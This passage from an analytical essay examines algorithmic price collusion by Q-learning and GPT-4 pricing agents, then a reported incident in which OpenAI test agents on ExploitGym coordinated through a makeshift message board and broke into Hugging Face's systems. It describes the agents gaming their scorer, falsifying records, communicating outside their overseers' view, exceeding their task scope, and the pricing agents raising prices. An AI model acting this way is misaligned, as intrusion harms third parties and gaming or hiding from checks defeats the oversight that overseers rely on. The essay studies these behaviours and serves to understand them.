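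Calvano and his co-authors have since accepted that some high prices arise this way. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls collusion "spurious" when programs reach high prices in markets where real collusion is impossible or couldn't last, and examines how different kinds of exploration lead to spurious or genuine collusion.

#### Telling the explanations apart

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the market from the 2020 experiment, then switched off the learning. They repeated the forced price cut and got much the same result. Prices returned to their earlier level in 98% of pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%.

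| Test | What to expect if punishment keeps prices high | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Force one program to raise its price to the monopoly level | The other program has little reason to cut its price. | The other program cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs. |
| Match a program with one that answers any cut by charging the competitive price forever | The program keeps its price high. | 77% of programs undercut their new partner within four periods. |
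| Calculate the most profitable plan against the partner, including repeated cuts | The plan earns no more than keeping the price high. | The plan would earn 17.5% more on average. |
| Match programs that trained with different partners | Programs with a general strategy still reach high prices. | Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. |

These tests aren't equally strong. In theory, a punishment scheme may respond to any departure from the usual price, including a rise. Programs from different pairs might also get into price wars merely because their original pairs had settled on different prices. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that programs did just as badly together when their original pairs had settled on the same price.

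The return to high prices is also weaker evidence of learned cooperation than it seemed. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables with random numbers and left the programs untrained, prices still returned to where they had been in 70% of trials. Training made the return faster and more reliable. With learning switched off, each pair of prices always leads to the same next pair, so the prices must eventually start repeating. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of programs, every possible starting point led to the same final prices or cycle of prices. Calvano and colleagues had found the same pattern in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs had learned to resume cooperation.

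The calculation of the most profitable plan conflicts with the results of the 2020 experiment. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions neither program could have earned more given what its partner did, and that the average loss was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe this figure covers single price changes, not longer plans, but the 2020 paper describes it as a comparison with the best response, so someone should run both calculations on the same programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs, a very small sample, under rules closer to the original ones, and the best plan still gained 10.4%.

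Incomplete learning doesn't explain every case either. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* found that, in some runs of the same market, more advanced programs learned high prices much faster than Q-learning does. Each program's strategy in those runs was the best response to the other's, so neither could have gained by cutting its price.

#### Whether the pair has an aim

The pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained return to particular prices after almost any disturbance, even one that could have led to higher profits. When one program moved to the monopoly price, it set off a price war in nearly every pair. If the programs were acting to raise joint profit, we would expect the other program to raise its price too. So a program that passes up a 17.5% gain does not seem to be doing so to raise the pair's joint profit.

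An observer who includes the learning rule in the system, however, sees the programs rebuild high profits after losing them. Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners and left the learning on. The profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. An observer has to measure the programs jointly to see this, because a table that a program learned with one partner is of little use with another. But the learning rule adjusts each program only by its own profit, so the recovery isn't evidence that either program pursues the other's profit.

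### Language models as sellers

A language model doesn't need this long training in a market, and a seller can give it instructions in ordinary words. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, into a market like the one in the 2020 experiment. They collected the data in December 2023 and January 2024, in runs of 300 periods. In each period, an agent received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. They instructed each agent to maximize long-run profit and didn't tell it that its competitor was also a program.

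Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first also told the agent not to undermine profitability, while the second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first version also said that a lower price usually sells more, so they knew the same about demand as the other agents. Neither version mentions cooperation, so a seller could choose the wording that leads to higher prices without intending that result.

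Unlike Q-learning programs, the agents also wrote down plans, which Fish and colleagues could test. Of 88,419 sentences in these plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's written reasons may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices.

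This is good evidence that such plans can raise prices. It doesn't show how much the plans raised prices in the original runs, where fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned a price war. The agents may have expressed the same concern in other words, though. The sentences that Fish and colleagues inserted are warnings about lost or eroded profit, in which a high price is a means to the seller's own profit. None of them mentions the competitor's profit.

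On average, the agents lowered their prices after the competitor lowered its own and raised them after the competitor did. This is closer to reward and punishment than the behavior of the Q-learning pairs, which cut their prices in both cases. But the finding comes from ordinary play rather than forced price changes, so it is weaker evidence about how the agents would respond to an unusual cut.

Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of their paper that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and for firms that use different pricing agents. Such agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms selling several goods did this, with each firm specializing, even though they couldn't communicate directly.

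### Evidence from real markets

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Language models may matter more in practice. Fish and colleagues mention that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

The best-known field evidence comes from German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a study of these stations by Stephanie Assad and others as evidence of algorithmic collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports the finding that adopting pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. The software therefore probably weakened competition, since better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without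 a competitor. But margins can't show whether the programs punished price cuts, explored too little or followed their owners' instructions.

### What antitrust law requires

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies to agreements between competitors. *Learning to Charge More* explains that firms generally act lawfully when they, or their programs, reach high prices without communicating. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need to allege more than parallel conduct, because companies may behave alike without agreeing. Two sellers face similar costs and can see each other's prices, so their prices may move together for the same reason that two agents make the same choice when both follow one coin flip. With no agreement to end, a remedy would also be hard to design, because a court can hardly order sellers to ignore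 each other's prices.

Liability therefore depends on agreement rather than aim. Even if two programs jointly aimed at high prices, their owners might not break the law as long as nobody had agreed to anything. Two sellers who agreed to fix prices would break the law even if their plan failed.

Early cases fit this approach easily. In *United States v. Topkins* (2015), poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. More recent disputes concern software that competitors share. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that it used landlords' private data to help them align their rents. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and makes it easier for plaintiffs to start such a case.

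The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2024, a US Senate bill, would have banned algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' nonpublic data. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) quotes the bill's summary, which also proposes an audit tool for antitrust enforcers.

These measures make it easier to challenge sellers who share data or software. They would help much less against two sellers whose separate programs see only public prices, as in the experiments. Officials have nevertheless warned sellers not to use their software as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

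Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which they can't do with a human manager. The test would have to force price rises as well as cuts and try the program with new partners. *Learning to Charge More* warns that tests designed to find punishment can miss programs that keep prices high without it, even though customers would overpay in either case. Abada and Lambin show that a regulator may be able to improve outcomes by intervening while the programs are still learning, so regulators may not need to find a conspiracy to help customers.

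## What the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The agents left tens of thousands of messages and long records of their reasoning, whereas a simple pricing program leaves only its prices and a table of numbers. An observer can therefore check a claim about the agents' purpose against what they wrote as well as what they did.

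Two detailed accounts came out in August. One, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra belong to METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt to Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. The other is a technical report by OpenAI.

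### The test and the attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

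Many of the tasks had no solution. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. On July 8, some of them found that they could leave messages in a shared service that supplied them with software. Within hours they had a way to compute the flag for any task without breaking into the target. Submitting it would have earned a perfect score, but the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI used no such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. Between July 10 and 13, they used login details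 left exposed online, and then flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to reach private data and take control of some of its infrastructure.

### How many agents took part

Published numbers differ mainly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI started on ExploitGym tasks |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the main message board |
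| About 700 | Agents on the board that took part in the attack |
| More than 70,000 | Messages and files on the board |
| About 1.2 million | Entries on the board (agents cut each file into many pieces) |
| More than 17,000 | Events that Hugging Face reconstructed from the intrusion |

The last figure, from Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), counts actions, not agents or messages. The others come from Wijk and colleagues. An essay in Social Europe puts the number of agents hacking Hugging Face at around 1,200, but that is the number of agents on the board. Even 700 is a broad count, since it includes agents that only did supporting work, such as searching the internet for Hugging Face login details.

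Few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues describe one that judged the activity malicious and stayed out, though they don't claim it was the only one. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took off joined it, so at most about 50 did not, and some of those may have been busy with their own tasks rather than refusing.

Other agents took part in the attack but ruled out some actions. One kept using stolen access but decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request private data. A different agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the agent that had asked complied. The agent that vetoed the email appears to be the one that had found the exposed login details. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three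 and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

### Four candidate purposes

| Candidate purpose | What it predicts | Main evidence for it | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the company | Agents pursue Hugging Face whatever it holds. | Hundreds of agents joined, and at the peak about 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack. | They went there for information about the test. |
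| Completing the assigned task | Agents use only the intended flaw, and give up if it can't work. | Early messages were mostly about valid solutions. | They carried on after deciding that their tasks were impossible. |
| Obtaining a high score | Agents hold back answers they expect the scorer to reject, and disguise cheating. | They held back correct flags and tried to alter their records. | Some put their own scores at risk for other agents. |
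| Learning how the scorer worked | Agents go wherever they expect to find its code or records of scored runs. | Nearly all of a sample of attackers mentioned it. | It doesn't explain why they wanted to know. |

#### Attacking the company

The agents' choice of targets counts against the first candidate, though a literal use of the maxim would pick it because the agents did attack Hugging Face. Agents began looking for a way in when the one that started the message board noticed that Hugging Face held restricted records of another model's attempts at a similar test. Agents also broke into OpenAI's software service and a rented computer that gave them better internet access, so they had no special interest in Hugging Face. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face might host the programs the agents were supposed to break into. That coordinator seemed to lose interest when others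 found no connection, though its run ended soon afterward and it may just have used up its budget.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is consistent with the behavior of the agent that left the machines running.

Hugging Face's lockout of the agents on July 13 also served as a crude intervention test. Some of the remaining agents waited for access to return, and one told the others that its route no longer worked. By then the board's hacking had shifted back to OpenAI's software service. Agents that wanted access to Hugging Face for its own sake would likely have tried harder to get back in. But this is weak evidence, because most of the attackers, including all eleven leading coordinators, had stopped running the day before, probably shut down by something outside their control.

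#### Completing the assigned task

OpenAI told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method. Some agents worked on that flaw, and agents with the same task formed teams. But others built versions of their target programs that were easier to break into and tried to get the originals replaced with these. An agent that wanted to solve the task as set would gain nothing from an easier target.

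The agents also recognized that they were acting outside the task. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on.

#### Obtaining a high score

The agents had the flag on the first night and could have stopped then if having it was all they cared about. They treated it as a danger because they expected the scorer to disqualify any agent whose record showed that it had seen the computed flag. They called such an agent "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in altering their records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified results, although the ones that Wijk and colleagues saw were small and obvious tests.

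Some agents gave up their own chances of success, which counts against this candidate. Agents on the board needed volunteers to find out how the scorer behaved by running experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own results. One agent planned such an experiment but canceled it minutes before submitting its work, because it estimated the risk to its own task at perhaps 20% or more and the chance of any benefit at below 5%. Others went ahead, though many of them were poisoned and already expected to fail. One of them reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero", which made the sacrifice rational.

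Where the observer draws the system boundary matters here, because an experiment that is a loss for the volunteer can be a good way to raise scores across the board as a whole. Suppose a volunteer has a 5% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The volunteer gives up 0.05 expected passes, and the group gains 3.

#### Learning how the scorer worked

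Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An AI system read their transcripts and listed each agent's apparent reasons. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other runs. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The system judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

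OpenAI, like early news reports in Fortune, The Decoder and elsewhere, says instead that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because at least 86 of the 100 agents showed an interest in both solutions and the scorer (97 showed one interest and 89 the other). A record of another agent's run might contain a solution and might also show how the scorer had treated it. Still, many agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution, so they were more likely to be interested in the scorer.

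Of the four candidates, a high score best describes what the agents were after. Their interest in the scorer explains why they chose Hugging Face, but Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, writes that they most often wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick or tamper with it. Learning about the scorer was therefore a means to a high score.

An experiment could test this. Suppose OpenAI had told the agents, in a way they believed, that nothing would check how they got the flag. Agents that wanted a high score would submit the flag and stop. Agents that wanted to understand the scorer would keep investigating it. Those that wanted to solve the task would return to the target program, and those that wanted to attack Hugging Face would keep attacking it. Nobody has run this experiment, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't have, because OpenAI had already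 shut down the main model and restricted access to it.

OpenAI did run a different test and found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software setup of OpenAI's commercial products. The behavior evidently depends heavily on the setting. But an agent with any of the four aims might obey an instruction to stay within bounds, so the result doesn't help determine which aim the agents had.

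### How far to trust the written reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes for itself as it works. Fish and colleagues could change their pricing agents' written plans to test whether the plans mattered. Nobody could do the same here because the main model had been shut down.

There are still good grounds for taking the agents' reasoning seriously. They wrote openly about cheating and faking records, which they would have had reason to hide if they thought the scorer was reading their reasoning. They seem to have assumed it wasn't. One asked itself whether it could manipulate the evidence and added, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" A search for agents that adjusted their reasoning to fool the scorer found none. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the models had less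 reason to learn to make theirs look acceptable.

The agents' actions matched their written reasoning. The agent that decided its experiment was too risky deleted it, and the one that accepted the veto appears not to have sent the email. Their behavior also supports the conclusion about scores, since agents that held a correct flag but did not submit it were acting as if they expected a check.

The numbers are less reliable than the individual quotations. The transcripts were far too long for Wijk and two colleagues to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyze them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding label, and the model's analysis didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. The three didn't have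 time to check the list of motives in detail, and they concede that they might not have noticed if GPT-5.6 Sol had lied. The difference between 60% and 30% could therefore be quite inaccurate, but it would take a much larger error to explain the scorer's presence in 97 of 100 transcripts.

Failing to find a kind of reasoning is weaker evidence than finding it. The searches found very little reasoning about deceiving people, as opposed to deceiving the scorer, but an AI system that reads charitably may miss such reasoning. The agents' reasons could also be vague. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that the logs there might contain something new and that it could "help broader ecosystem". That agent may have had no definite plan that the attack was meant to serve.

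### What training had rewarded

The Social Europe essay claims that training had reinforced the hacking and the coordination. METR had urged AI companies to investigate how such "motives" arise from training and deployment, as The Decoder reported, but that question lay outside the scope of its own investigation. The evidence therefore comes from OpenAI, which went back over its training runs and found three habits:

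| Habit | Example from training | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | An agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward. | Rose during the training runs that contributed to the incident |
| Breaking into nearby systems | An agent had to give a post a certain time, but the website had no such option. It took control of the underlying system, changed the time and received a reward. | Rose during one of these runs |
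| Improvised messaging | Agents used shared systems to exchange notes when their official messaging tool was off. | Roughly constant overall, but the more serious cases rose sharply |

The claim holds for these habits, since OpenAI says that training reinforced the improvised messaging and that this "likely" made it easier for agents to think of a message board during the test. But OpenAI's examples of rewarded behavior come from other tasks, and none is an attack on Hugging Face.

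Impossible tasks can teach a model to cheat. Suppose a model attempts a broken task 1,000 times in training. In 980 attempts it works honestly and fails. In the other 20 it finds a way around the rules, and the grading program passes it. Honest work on this task never earns a reward, so only the cheating can become more common. OpenAI admits that in training on this scale it can't easily ensure that every problem has a proper solution.

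If purposes depend on history, as Millikan argues, there is more reason to call an effect a purpose when training rewarded it than when it merely happened. Rewards for getting around obstacles help explain why the model gets around obstacles. The break-in at Hugging Face can't explain any of the agents' habits in this way, because it came after the training that had shaped them. The habits led to it once, in a test with many impossible tasks and a shared place to leave notes.

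OpenAI had also unintentionally tested what would happen if the messaging was disrupted. On July 6 it replaced the software service, which erased an earlier message board. The next round of tests began on July 7, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving one another messages by a new method. These were new runs, and the agent that started the main board didn't know about the others. The board came back because the trained model tended to produce one, not because any single agent was defending it. An observer who didn't count training as part of the system would have missed this cause.

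When the agent copied the original software during training, it both produced the right output and received a passing grade, so we can't tell from the reward which of the two the model learned to pursue. In ExploitGym, the agents had the right output, the flag, but kept working because they expected it to receive a failing grade. That suggests they had learned to pursue the grade.

### Whose purpose it was

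Even if the agents were pursuing a high score, that purpose may not have been their own. The essay in Social Europe argues that it wasn't. It defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals" and tests for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. On this view, the agents failed because they never questioned the absurd assignment people gave them. The essay argues that real agents would have broken out to be free, whereas these broke out to raise their score.

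The author also addresses details that seem to conflict with this reading. Agents described "sacrificing" themselves, but the author considers this human language for something routine, since such systems often start and stop copies of themselves and OpenAI had trained these models to help one another. The same model refused in some runs and joined in others, which the author attributes to random variation rather than principle.

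The essay is right that nothing in the record suggests a wish for freedom. But it treats "the assigned goal" as a single thing, when OpenAI assigned both a task and a rule about how to do it. The agents spent days evading the rule. They pursued the grade, which OpenAI had wanted only as a measure of skill. The argument about refusals is reasonable for one refusal among hundreds, though variation alone can't settle the matter, since people also keep to their principles on some days and not on others.

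The author adds that crediting AI systems with agency would let their makers escape responsibility. That doesn't follow, because an owner has to answer for a dog that chases a cyclist even though the dog does so for its own reasons.

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that AI agents do have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that people or other outside sources impose them, while living things have purposes of their own. He says this remains true even when AI systems start to pursue goals that conflict with what people want, so the agents' disobedience would not count against his view. He thinks AI systems could come to have their own purposes, because the difference isn't a matter of biology, and he sees "tiny hints" of this already. But he would prefer that people build AI systems as tools and that only living things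 have purposes of their own.

If OpenAI's account is correct, the company deliberately imposed persistence and teamwork but didn't intend to impose a habit of cheating, which came from rewards it had failed to notice. A purpose can evidently come from outside an agent without anyone intending it. But natural selection also shapes animals from outside and without intention, so an outside origin isn't enough to make a purpose "externally imposed". Shea says the difference is that purposes in nature arise together with goal-directed behavior, which he says current AI systems lack.

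The agents' unassigned help for one another is the evidence hardest to reconcile with either view. One agent noted that its task didn't tell agents to help each other. Another called its contribution "altruistic" because the results would arrive after its own run had ended. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a successor with a bigger budget, which handed out hundreds of assignments. By then, agents on the board were looking for a general way to fool the scorer on everyone's tasks. No instruction contained that aim, and agents sometimes put it ahead of the scores they had been assigned to earn. If a group's purpose is its own when nobody assigned it and members will make sacrifices for it, this aim seems to have been the board's own.

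A defender of Shea can reply that training explains the help as well. OpenAI had rewarded cooperation, and the agents may have taken requests on the board for instructions. Helping was also often a small sacrifice, since poisoned agents had little to lose. This explains well where the helpfulness came from, but people learn to help others from their upbringing, and few would say that their kindness therefore belongs to their parents. The better reply is that every project on the board, including the sacrifices, was a way for some agent to pass ExploitGym, so the board's new aim was never independent of that goal. To show that the group had an end of its own, an observer would need to see it keep pursuing something after every member had secured a passing grade. Most of the agents stopped running before that could happen.
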